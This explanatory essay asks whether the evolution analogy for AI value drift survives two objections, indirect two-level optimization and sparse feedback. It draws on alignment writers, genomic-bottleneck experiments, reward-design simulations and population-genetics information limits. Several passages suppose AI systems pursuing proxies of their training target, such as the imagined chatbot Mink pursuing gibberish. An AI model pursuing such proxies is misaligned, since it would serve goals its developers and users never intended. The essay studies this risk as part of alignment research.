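# Two-level optimization and sparse feedback: does evolution's record with human values carry over to AI training?

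## The argument from human evolution and the two differences raised against it

The argument from human evolution is one of the oldest arguments in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. It starts from a fact about people. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced a species whose members use contraception, adopt strangers' children and sweeten their coffee with powders that contain no calories. What people want and what selection favoured overlap, but they are plainly different things. Some writers take this as a warning about AI. Developers also shape a system by favouring whatever performs well, so these writers expect the system to end up wanting something other than what it was trained for. A short name for the gap between what a process selected or trained for and what its products came to want is *value drift*.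 (Genetic drift is something else: random change in gene frequencies.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have done the most to make the argument known, most recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One common reply is that natural selection could change only genomes, whereas AI training changes the network itself. Another is that natural selection had very little feedback to go on, whereas much of AI training has a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both differences, so the dispute is over whether they matter.

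### Fitness, selection, weights and gradient descent

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of additional offspring the relative has, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene for giving up one child so that a full sister can raise three more would therefore spread (3/2 > 1), but a gene for doing the same for a first cousin would not (3/8 < 1). Fitness concerns the spread of heritable traits, not the quantity of DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay against the whole analogy between evolution and AI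 training, illustrates this with an animal that packs extra copies of its genome into every cell without gaining any fitness.

Natural selection needs three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the variation. Mutation and sexual recombination keep supplying new variants, and those whose bearers leave more descendants become more common. The process has no foresight. It works on genomes because parents pass them on biologically, whereas what a parent has learned is lost when the parent dies, unless the parent teaches it. The genome specifies how a brain grows, including its *reward circuitry*, the parts that determine which experiences reinforce behaviour. The brain then learns over a lifetime.

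A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, has 126 layers and about 405 billion weights. The weights, which no programmer sets by hand, contain everything the network has learned and determine its *policy*, the mapping from situations to outputs.

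*Gradient descent* sets them. The course notes in Boston University's *NN I* compare it to being lost in foggy mountains and looking for a valley: the walker checks which way the ground falls most steeply, takes a few steps, and checks again. Height stands for the loss, a measure of error on some batch of examples, and the walker's position stands for all the weights at once. For each weight *w* the computer works out how the loss *L* would change if that weight were slightly different, and then moves it a little in the helpful direction:

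*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is the step size. During pretraining, the first and largest stage for a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at tasks and the training process makes well-scored behaviour more likely. If a whole attempt gets one score, with none for its separate steps, that score is an *outcome reward*.

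### The argument, step by step

The compact version is item 16 in a list of dangers that Yudkowsky first posted in 2022, now available as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Chapter 4 of the 2025 book, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, tells it at length. Laid out as three premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of modern humans, hard and for a very long time, for one simple criterion: inclusive genetic fitness.
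2. The humans who resulted do not pursue that criterion. They pursue *proxies*, things that went along with fitness in past conditions but can come apart from it.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the way that counts. Both adjust a system's insides until its outward behaviour scores well, and neither thereby makes the scoring criterion into the system's goal.
4. So a capable AI system will probably come to pursue proxies of its training target, and the gap will show when it has options that it lacked in training.

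Contraception is the standard illustration of the second premise. Without it, the desire for sex led to children often enough for selection to favour the desire. Reliable contraception broke the link between the desire and having children, but left the desire unchanged. Few people live like the creatures Yudkowsky imagines in an early essay on the website Read the Sequences, who care only about fitness. These creatures would have no interest in sex with birth control, would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

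Some people dispute the premise. Soares, posting as So8res, mentions "a bunch of pushback" against his claim that humans do not maximize their genetic fitness, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* counts most people as partly aligned with genetic fitness, since they want a future containing people much like themselves. They may well be partly aligned with it, but that doesn't mean they maximize it. A couple who could raise six healthy children but stop at two, because they also want time and money for other things, are not maximizing fitness, however much they love their children.

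Yudkowsky also emphasizes the timing. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the link between human wants and fitness held through the adoption of farming and broke late, during a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. If AI follows the same course, a long record of good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A resemblance between two processes would be weak support on its own, but Yudkowsky also offers a mechanism. A false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a system with the wrong goal may behave perfectly in every case that training covers, leaving no error to correct. He expects this of both selection and gradient descent. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), similarly predicts that AI systems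 will care about "correlates of the training signal" in odd and specific ways, much as humans like ice cream frozen but not melted.

The book makes the argument mostly through stories. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the case for and against the book, chapter 4 has two aliens guessing what evolved humans will want. One expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects them to have a collection of drives that merely correlate with fitness, and turns out to be right when humans invent sucralose and contraception. The chapter then turns to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to delight its users and keep them paying. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Mink's equivalent of sucralose might be strings of gibberish that no delighted user ever typed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025),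 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the chapter spends some 800 words on the aliens and over 1,400 on Mink's makers, and cites practically no experiments on real AI systems. That is a fair criticism of the chapter, but a lack of experiments doesn't make the argument's premises false.

The weak reading of the conclusion is that an optimizer *can* produce a system whose goals differ from the criterion it was optimized for. One case is enough to establish this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. The critics reject the word "probably" in step 4 by attacking premise 3.

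### The level objection

Natural selection acted on genomes, whereas AI training adjusts a model's weights. Human values formed through learning in the brain, which selection could influence only indirectly, through the genome.

This arrangement is *two-level optimization*, in which an outer process adjusts the settings of an inner learning process, and the inner process shapes behaviour. Learning turns a genome *g* and the experiences *e* of one life into the brain's adult connections *w*, so *w* = Learn(*g*, *e*). Fitness *F* depends on behaviour, and therefore on *w*. Selection favours genomes for which *F*(Learn(*g*, *e*)) is high, but it can alter only *g*. If a child picks up an ambition that will leave her with fewer descendants, selection can't remove it from her brain. At most, genes that make such ambitions more likely become slightly rarer in the next generation. Gradient descent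 computes a loss *L*(*w*), where *w* is now the network's weights, and changes *w* directly.

Barnett and colleagues liken natural selection to tuning a "meta-algorithm", a program that trains another network. They argue that it would be unsurprising if that network's quirks were hard to predict from the outer objective, and that this difficulty reveals little about a network that gradient descent shapes directly. They add that a genome holds very little information compared with a brain. This point belongs with the level objection rather than the feedback objection, because it concerns how much the outer process can specify.

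The objection assumes that lifetime learning plays a large part in forming human values. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who develops the contrast between outer and inner algorithms in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks it does. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he describes evolution as mostly designing a learning algorithm. He notes that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives lifetime learning a smaller part, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school. The more of human motivation the genome specifies in advance, the more directly selection shaped it, and the weaker the level objection is.

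### The density objection

*Feedback density* is how much information about performance the optimizer receives per unit of behaviour. A human life contains decades of choices, but selection depends on little more than how many copies of the person's genes reach the next generation, which doesn't show which choices helped. Pretraining, by contrast, provides a correct answer at every token.

In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), Zack M. Davis's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist raises this objection. She argues that sparse rewards should be expected to produce the loose connection we see between fitness and human desires. Many different sets of drives would have yielded about the same number of descendants, and accidents of the ancestral environment determined which set humans got. A network that has to match billions of input–output pairs has much less room to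 vary. This objection about the density of feedback doesn't depend on selection acting through genomes. It would apply equally if selection could rewire adult brains directly but still received only one tally per lifetime.

The two objections are therefore independent, and actual processes fill all four combinations:

| | Sparse feedback | Dense feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect** (the optimizer sets up a learner) | Natural selection on genomes | Learning within a lifetime, taking genetic fitness as the target |
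| **Direct** (the optimizer changes what produces behaviour) | Training on outcome rewards | Pretraining on text; learning within a lifetime, taking the brain's own rewards as the target |

Learning within a lifetime appears twice because its classification depends on the target. A brain gets steady signals from taste, pain, warmth and other people's faces, and it adjusts the connections that produce behaviour. This process is direct and dense with respect to those signals. But they come from reward circuitry that the genome specified and are only proxies for fitness, so the influence of fitness is indirect, however often the signals arrive.

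Outcome-reward training is the awkward case for anyone who relies on density. In its simplest form, the update after an attempt is proportional to

*R* · Σ ∇ log *p*(token)

where *R* is the score, the sum runs over every token the model produced, and ∇ log *p* is the change to the weights that would make that token likelier. All the weights can move, so the process is as direct as pretraining. Yet a thousand tokens of work share a single *R*, which does not show which of them deserved it. The level objection applies here in full and the density objection hardly at all. Developers commonly put language models through reinforcement learning after pretraining, as Davis's pessimist is quick to point out.

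The difference in directness is also doubtful in one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model against it. *IABIED Book Review* likens the first stage to evolution fixing the reward circuitry and the second to a lifetime of learning under it.

### Three possible verdicts

A difference between evolution and AI training can be real and still have no bearing on value drift. Suppose a car with worn tyres and broken headlights slides off an icy road at noon. If the next car has working headlights, that is an improvement but no reason to expect it to stay on the road, because the accident did not depend on the lights. New tyres would be a reason, because they would give the car more grip.

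The same test can be applied to levels and density by considering how a given cause of human value drift would have operated if selection had edited brains directly, or had received feedback on every action, with everything else unchanged. The difference *removes* the cause if the cause would have disappeared, *weakens* it if it would have operated less strongly, and *misses* it if it would have operated just as before. A difference keeps the lesson of human evolution from carrying over to AI only if the drift depended on that difference. Since the drift may have had several causes, a difference can remove some and miss others. Removing a cause takes away a reason to expect drift in AI but does not show that there will be none. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* leaves open the possibility that the argument's conclusion is true.

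On the analogy as a whole, writers divide roughly as follows.

- **Removes:** Barnett and colleagues hold that the differences "directly undermine" the argument, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* treats evolution's failure to instil its criterion through a genome as "extremely weak evidence" about training networks.
- **Weakens:** the essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* finds grounds for hope in targeted weight updates, but still counts instilling values robustly as a hard problem.
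- **Misses:** Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" in *AGI Ruin* and dismisses it, and in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* he and Soares grant both differences and draw no comfort from either.

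## How selection shapes a mind through the genome

The strength of the level objection depends on how much of a person's mind natural selection could shape. A change in DNA has to act through the growth of a brain and many years of learning before it changes what someone wants.

### From a gene variant to the next generation

A mutation might alter a gene that is active in the developing brain, so that sugar triggers a somewhat stronger reward signal than usual. A girl who carries the mutation still has to learn about figs and honey and where to find them, because the mutation doesn't encode any of that. When she tries a ripe fig, her reward circuitry responds strongly, and the connections that led her to reach for it become stronger. After some years she knows which trees bear fruit in which month, and she likes going to them. If calories are scarce, she is a little better fed than her neighbours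 and has slightly more surviving children, each with an even chance of inheriting the variant.

The last step is arithmetic. If *p* is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, *W* the average number of copies that each copy of the variant leaves in the next generation, and *W*avg the same average for all copies together, the new share is

*p*(next) = *p* · *W* / *W*avg

A variant with a 2% reproductive advantage and a 1% share of the population grows to a share of about 1.02% in one generation. At that rate, it needs about 230 generations to reach half the population. What the girl has learned about fig trees does not change the DNA she passes on.

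Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, applies the same causal chain to a present-day example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example of drift. The ancestral environment favoured circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt. When people today eat ice cream, it activates this circuitry and makes them more inclined to eat ice cream again, so they learn the preference rather than getting it directly from selection. Food companies earn money by making products that activate the circuitry as strongly as possible.

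### Two searches, one inside the other

The chain contains two searches. Let *r*(*g*) be the reward signal that the circuitry specified by genome *g* produces. Within one life, learning adjusts the brain's connections, *w* = Learn(*g*, *e*), so that behaviour brings in more of this reward. Across generations, selection pushes the population towards

best *g* = arg max E[ *F*( Learn(*g*, *e*) ) ]

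where "arg max" means the genome for which the following quantity is largest, E is an average over the environments that individuals might be born into, and *F* is fitness. The outer search is for fitness and the inner search is for *r*(*g*), and *F* appears nowhere inside the learner. The formula gives the direction of the push and doesn't imply that any population has arrived.

Gradient descent has a single level. The loss *L* depends directly on the network's weights, and ∂*L*/∂*w* gives every weight its own correction. The corresponding quantity for selection, the effect on fitness of a small change to the genome, has two factors:

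∂*F*/∂*g* = ∂*F*/∂*w* · ∂*w*/∂*g*

This is only schematic, because selection doesn't calculate either factor. Variants arise and some leave more copies. The second factor causes the difficulty, because it stands for all of brain development and learning. Suppose a man spends his evenings carving elaborate spoons that nobody needs, and would have had another child if he had cared less about spoons. Changing a few of the connections in his brain would fix this. For selection to make that change, some mutation would have to alter those connections in people like him without also reducing the patience that makes him good at carving spears. Such a mutation may not exist. Gradient descent doesn't need one, because it can change connections directly.

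### Genome and training code

Pope sorts the parts of any current learning system into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the brain's pattern of connections) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Activations | Activations |

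Activations are a system's momentary states, such as which neurons are firing or which numbers a network has computed for the current input. Selection acts on the top row, and gradient descent acts on the middle row.

Byrnes draws a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The genome corresponds to the repository of code for training an agent, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent. His table leaves out evolution because engineers design the learning algorithm. He expects them to keep doing so, because automated search suits very complicated algorithms that take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out.

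The match between genome and training code is rough. Pope himself notes that the genome directly configures a small part of the connectome, including the circuits that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The biology is also messier than the word "code" suggests. *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, a June 2026 explainer in Quanta Magazine, describes our genetic heritage as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. The table is more useful as a guide to where a system keeps what it has learned than as a description of how cells use DNA.

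Pope draws two conclusions from it. The first is that the move from the savannah to the city did not put a trained system into new conditions. Each generation learns afresh, so people then and people now are the products of separate training runs on different data, and he is not surprised that they want different things. This is right about individuals, since no one alive today grew up in the environment of 100,000 years ago. It is less convincing about the reward circuitry, which selection tuned in one environment and people now use in another. That circuitry did carry over into new conditions, though it belongs to the top row of the table, not the middle one.

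His other conclusion is that a person's genome and environment *screen off* evolution's influence on that person's values. In terms of probability,

P(*w* | *g*, *e*, evolutionary history) = P(*w* | *g*, *e*)

Anyone who knew a person's genome and environment completely would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of selection. In this sense, the genome and environment screen off selection. This causal claim is hard to dispute, but selection can still help explain those values. A recipe and its ingredients screen off the cook who wrote the recipe, yet the cook's sweet tooth explains why the cake has so much sugar. In AI training, the code, data and random numbers likewise screen off the developers' intentions. Screening off is a reason to look for the mechanism of human drift in reward circuitry and learning, but it doesn't show that the relation between selection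 and its products is uninformative.

### What fits in a genome

If selection could have specified every connection of an adult brain in the genome, the two levels of optimization would nearly merge. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the human genome is too small for this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 10⁸ base pairs of DNA. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which gives about 2 × 10⁸ bits. The worm's 302 neurons allow about 9 × 10⁴ possible connections, so its genome has ample room to list them all. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but the cortex has some 10¹⁰ neurons, and specifying their wiring would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times what the genome can hold.

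The genome can hold rules for wiring. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that produces a grid of any size. Whether short rules can also produce a network with a particular skill is less obvious, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Their main network had about 600,000 weights. A much smaller "genomic" network, with about 2,000, took the labels of any two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network for a few steps, fitted the genomic network to the resulting weights, used it to generate new starting weights for the main network, and repeated the cycle.

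With random initial weights, the main network recognized 10% of digits before training and about 98% after. With initial weights generated by the genomic network, which was 322 times smaller, it recognized 94% before any training. With a 1,038-fold compression, it recognized 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy before training fell to chance, so the compressed rules encoded more than the overall distribution of the weights.

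Even a small genome can therefore leave room for selection to build in a good deal of specific ability, and the researchers point to spiders that spin webs and rats that fear the smell of foxes. But they fitted the genomic network to weights that the main network had already learned, and no biological process reads the connections of a successful adult and writes a summary into the DNA of eggs and sperm. The experiment shows that compact rules for a skilled network exist, but it doesn't show that selection would find them. A network that started from the digit-trained rules learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. When the original task was more complex, Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression did improve learning on new tasks and datasets.

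### Pointing at a concept that does not exist yet

Even with more storage, a genome would face another problem, which the alignment researcher Alex Turner describes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which weights will hold the concept or in what form, so nobody can write code in advance that finds it and attaches a reward to it. Turner argues that the genome is in the same position with ideas such as death, family or cheating on a partner, which form after birth at no predictable place in the brain. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and makes the person afraid.

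His argument exempts signals that arrive at a fixed location in the body. The retina is in the same place in everyone, so a genome could wire a detector for cute faces to it and have the detector trigger reward. In his view, though, the genome cannot access most of what people learn to think about.

Turner considers whether concepts settle in roughly the same place in every brain, and offers people born blind as a counterexample. Their brains divide up the work very differently. A circuit tied to the place where sighted people keep the concept of a person would miss it in people born blind, so if human kindness depended on such a circuit, they would lack something important in how they come to care about others. He assumes they don't. He originally gave less than a 4% chance that some other circuit had evolved for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the researcher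 Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 8%. He later lowered that to 3%, partly because of old research that found chicks' supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg. These figures are one person's hunches and indicate only how confident he is in the view.

Fear of snakes is only an apparent counterexample. A snake is a thing in the world, not a sensation, but the innate part of the fear responds to a shape under either of two accounts. Shuvaev and colleagues list the fear among the abilities that monkeys have soon after birth. A commenter on Turner's essay describes a more recent account, in which the visual system directs extra attention to snake-like and spider-like shapes, so fear is more likely to become attached to them through experience. A garden hose in long grass can set off the innate response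 even if the word "snake" in a biology exam does not. An adult who refuses to go camping in snake country does have a fear tied to a concept, but that fear was learned on top of the response to the shape.

One of the more forceful comments holds that the genome didn't need to find goals inside a learned model of the world, because bodies had systems for regulating food, temperature and mating long before they had large brains. The genome could connect new learning machinery to these older systems through internal sensations such as hunger. Another comment describes what its writer calls proxy matching, in which a crude innate detector picks out the right learned circuit at a critical moment and then lets that circuit take over. Imprinting is the standard example. A gosling has no concept of its mother when it hatches, but it tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually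 her and sometimes a person.

These replies show that inaccessibility is a matter of degree. A genome can reach a learned concept if something simple, such as a shape, a smell or a bodily sensation, reliably accompanies it at the right time. The genome then specifies a response to that simple cue, which is a proxy for the concept. Selection could not use such a cue to reach the concept of genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had that concept.

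The same distinction explains how genes can contribute to differences in people's values even if the genome doesn't specify those values. A gene that makes novelty a little more rewarding would shift many adult preferences, perhaps about things as different as travel and politics, without encoding any of them. This answers an objection from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Pope and Turner, raises the objection that if genes contribute to differences in values, the genome must specify values. One commenter on the critique guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

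### Why the best reward for fitness is usually something else

Economists and computer scientists have worked out why a reward signal that tracked fitness as closely as possible would do badly. Selection could in principle have favoured such a signal, for example one that gave pleasure only at the birth of each child.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from an agent that understands the world perfectly. For that agent, caring only about the expected number of descendants is the best possible motivation, strictly better than any that also values food or sex in themselves. They then take the perfect understanding away. The agent has to decide whether to eat something that is risky to get. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it declines, with probability *q*. It has only an estimate *δ* of the difference *p* − *q*. Reproducing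 is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth an additional *y* in itself, so it eats whenever

*y* + *δ* > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* that maximizes fitness satisfies

E[ *p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y* ] = 0

The pleasure of eating should leave the agent undecided exactly when eating and declining are, on average, equally good for its fitness. If the agent judges these cases correctly, *y* should be zero and it should care only about reproducing. If it misjudges them, a liking or dislike for eating itself corrects the error.

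In one example, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is pure noise. The best *y* is 1/3. An agent that cares only about reproducing succeeds 50% of the time. One that also enjoys eating succeeds about 52.5% of the time, and one that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time. Enjoying eating therefore closes a little under half of the gap caused by not knowing *q*.

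Better knowledge would help more than a liking, but it is much harder for selection to produce. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right degree of liking, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. A built-in understanding of vitamin A would require far more. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages and probably guide us less well than our tastes do. Their model includes this difficulty by making the agent interpret every kind of evidence with the same rule; an agent that could reason perfectly about each situation would need no tastes.

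The problem is worse for agents that must learn from experience which foods are good for them. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an argument by the economist Arthur Robson that such an agent would have too small a sample to learn from if it valued only descendants. A person eats several times a day but might have only six children in a lifetime, years after the meals in question.

Computer experiments show how large the effect can be. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a simulated learner in a small grid of rooms with food in one corner and water in another. The learner gained one point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The positions of food and water changed between lives, so each learner had to find them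 by trial and error. It did this with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let learners live for 75,000 steps with each, and compared average fitness.

The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. It penalized thirst itself, although thirst did not count toward the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked when the added penalty for thirst was 0.04, and learners with too large a penalty spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

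A second experiment in the same paper hid food in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a higher reward for opening a box than for other things a hungry learner could do. Learners with this reward played with the boxes while they were empty, and were ready to eat from them as soon as food appeared. Learners with a fitness-based reward had to start learning from scratch when the food appeared.

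The most lopsided result comes from a follow-up paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm it could see only on reaching it. Once the bird had eaten the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves using a model of the world that it learned as it went, but the model treated the bird's current observation as all the information it needed. The researchers varied how much the bird was rewarded for eating and for doing things it had not recently done in the same place. The average number of worms eaten over lives of 10,000 steps, in 200 sampled environments, was as follows:

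| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird that cared only about eating did far worse than one that wandered at random. It usually got stuck because its faulty model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best bird had the same faulty model, but its strong preference for novelty kept it moving between corridors.

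As Singh and colleagues point out, the best candidate reward could not do worse than the fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward was itself a candidate. The informative results are the size of the gap and what produced it. The researchers also chose which features a reward could depend on, and they used food eaten as a stand-in for reproduction. The advantage of a proxy comes from the learner's limits. A simple fitness-based reward would be enough if the learner had a long enough life, a stable environment, and a learning method and senses good enough to find the best behaviour eventually.

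Other simulations let populations evolve without an experimenter to rank the candidates. David Ackley and Michael Littman described an early one in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Each simulated creature inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and its output trained the action network. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone. The review *Learning and evolution* cites this work for the idea that evolution may turn ordinary sensory information, which carries very little direct information about fitness, into a reinforcement signal that the creature generates for itself. In the more recent *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), agents inherit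 a reward function from a parent, and their age and energy level determine when they die or reproduce, so a reward function spreads only if the agents that have it multiply.

When an outer process can shape behaviour only by choosing rewards for a limited learner, even a successful search will usually end in proxies, so a gap between reward and fitness doesn't show that selection worked badly. This is the best support for the level objection from the mechanics, because it identifies a cause of the human outcome that depends on having two levels. In the experiment with food and water, an optimizer that could write the route to the water directly into the learner would not need to make thirst unpleasant. This support is limited because the water was in a different place in every life. No fixed route would have worked, and even an optimizer with direct access to brains would have had to leave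 some learning to the individual.

### What outlives the learner

Pope's case also relies on the fact that what an individual learns is lost when it dies. Each generation has to relearn its parents' skills, knowledge and values, whereas gradient descent keeps adding to the same weights.

Critics reply that this exaggerates the loss. Animals pass on a great deal outside their DNA sequence: chemical marks that affect which genes are active, hormones in the womb, symbiotic microbes, altered surroundings such as a beaver's dam, and above all behaviour that the young can copy. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another perform it, and these neurons may contribute to imitation. The critics argue that handing down useful lessons is such an obvious advantage that it would be odd if lineages had left most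 of it unused until humans came along. Pope allows for some of this, since he counts demonstrations and instruction from the previous generation among the things descendants learn from.

The defence of the claim that an animal's learning is lost when it dies is that animals pass on very little general knowledge outside the genome. Young beavers may inherit a pond from their parents' dam, but not an understanding of how water behaves. Language does carry general knowledge, which is why human culture can accumulate over centuries while the lessons of most other animals cannot. Humans, the species the whole argument is about, are therefore the clearest exception to the claim.

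In the notation used above, non-genetic inheritance means that a child's environment *e* depends partly on the brains of the previous generation. This makes human learning more continuous across generations, and a little more like a single long training run. But fitness still doesn't directly adjust anyone's brain. Children copy what adults do and believe what they teach, whether or not it helped those adults have descendants. An idea can also spread because it is memorable or because its holders recruit energetically. For example, a monastic order whose members have no children can last for a thousand years if it keeps finding novices. Culture is in this sense a further search, with a criterion for success that can differ entirely from genetic fitness.

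## How much information selection and training signals carry

According to the density objection, selection received little information, while gradient descent receives a great deal. Both amounts can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits when it happens, so a less likely result carries more information.

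### One generation of selection

In the update described earlier, a variant's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a tutorial on known results in population genetics, points out that this is also the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The old shares correspond to the beliefs held beforehand, and relative fitness corresponds to the evidence. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one generation moves the shares:

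*D* = Σ *q*ᵢ · log₂( *q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the share of variant *i* before selection and *q*ᵢ its share afterwards.

If a gene variant (an allele) makes up half of all copies of its gene and gives a 1% reproductive advantage, average fitness is 1.005 and the variant's new share is 0.5 × 1.01 / 1.005, or about 0.5025. Putting 0.5025 and 0.4975 into the formula gives about 0.000018 bits. When fitness differences are small, the divergence is roughly proportional to the variance in fitness, so doubling the advantage would quadruple the number of bits.

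The divergences of single generations do not add up to the divergence over the whole period. If the allele completely replaces its rival, the divergence between the first generation and the last is exactly 1 bit, but the divergences from each generation to the next sum to only about 0.0036 bits. This is because KL divergence grows with the square of the change when changes are small, so if a small change is split into ten equal steps, their divergences sum to about a tenth of the divergence for the whole change. Dividing 1 bit by the first generation's 0.000018 bits gives 56,000 generations, but the allele needs only about 460 to reach a share of 99%. By then it has moved 0.92 bits from its starting point, an average per generation of over 100 times the first generation's figure.

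The size of the population matters too. The next generation is a finite sample, so chance moves the allele's share up or down whatever its advantage. With an effective population of 10,000, one generation of chance typically moves it by about 0.5 percentage points, twice the 0.25 points that selection adds. As a rough ceiling on the information that gets through this noise, Fruit of Preterition gives

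½ · ln( 1 + *N* · Var(ln *w*) )

where *N* is the effective population size and *w* is fitness. The result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For the same allele it comes to 0.16 bits per generation, almost 9,000 times the earlier figure. The two don't conflict. The KL divergence is what one randomly chosen member of the new generation reveals about selection, and the larger figure is what all 10,000 members reveal together. Anyone who quotes "bits per generation" for evolution should therefore specify which of them they mean.

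### Speed limits, with and without sex

Another approach starts from the fitness a population loses during selection. While a better variant is spreading, some individuals still carry the worse one, so average fitness is lower than it would be if all of them carried the better one. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 that this shortfall, added up over the whole replacement, is −ln *p*₀ nats, where *p*₀ is the better variant's starting share. The total doesn't depend on the size of the variant's advantage, because stronger selection increases the shortfall per generation but finishes sooner. The total is 1 bit for a variant that starts at one half, and about 14 bits for one that starts as a single copy among 20,000.

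In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura used this cost to calculate how fast a population can gain genetic information. If it can bear a shortfall of about 20% per generation, it gains 0.2 / ln 2, or about 0.29, bits per generation. Kimura estimated that around 10⁸ bits had accumulated since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. In *A speed limit for evolution* (1995), Robert Worden put the limit at a few bits per generation for all of a species' traits together and a fraction of a bit for the brain. He estimated that at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic design information separate the human brain from the chimpanzee brain.

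Sexual reproduction can raise the limit greatly. The equations in Fruit of Preterition's tutorial leave it out because recombination breaks up the types whose shares they track. David MacKay included it in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population that relies on mutation alone gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, siblings inherit different mixtures of their parents' good and bad positions, and the number of good ones varies among them by roughly √*G*. Removing the less fit half then raises the average by about that much, which is 10,000 for a genome with 10⁸ relevant positions.

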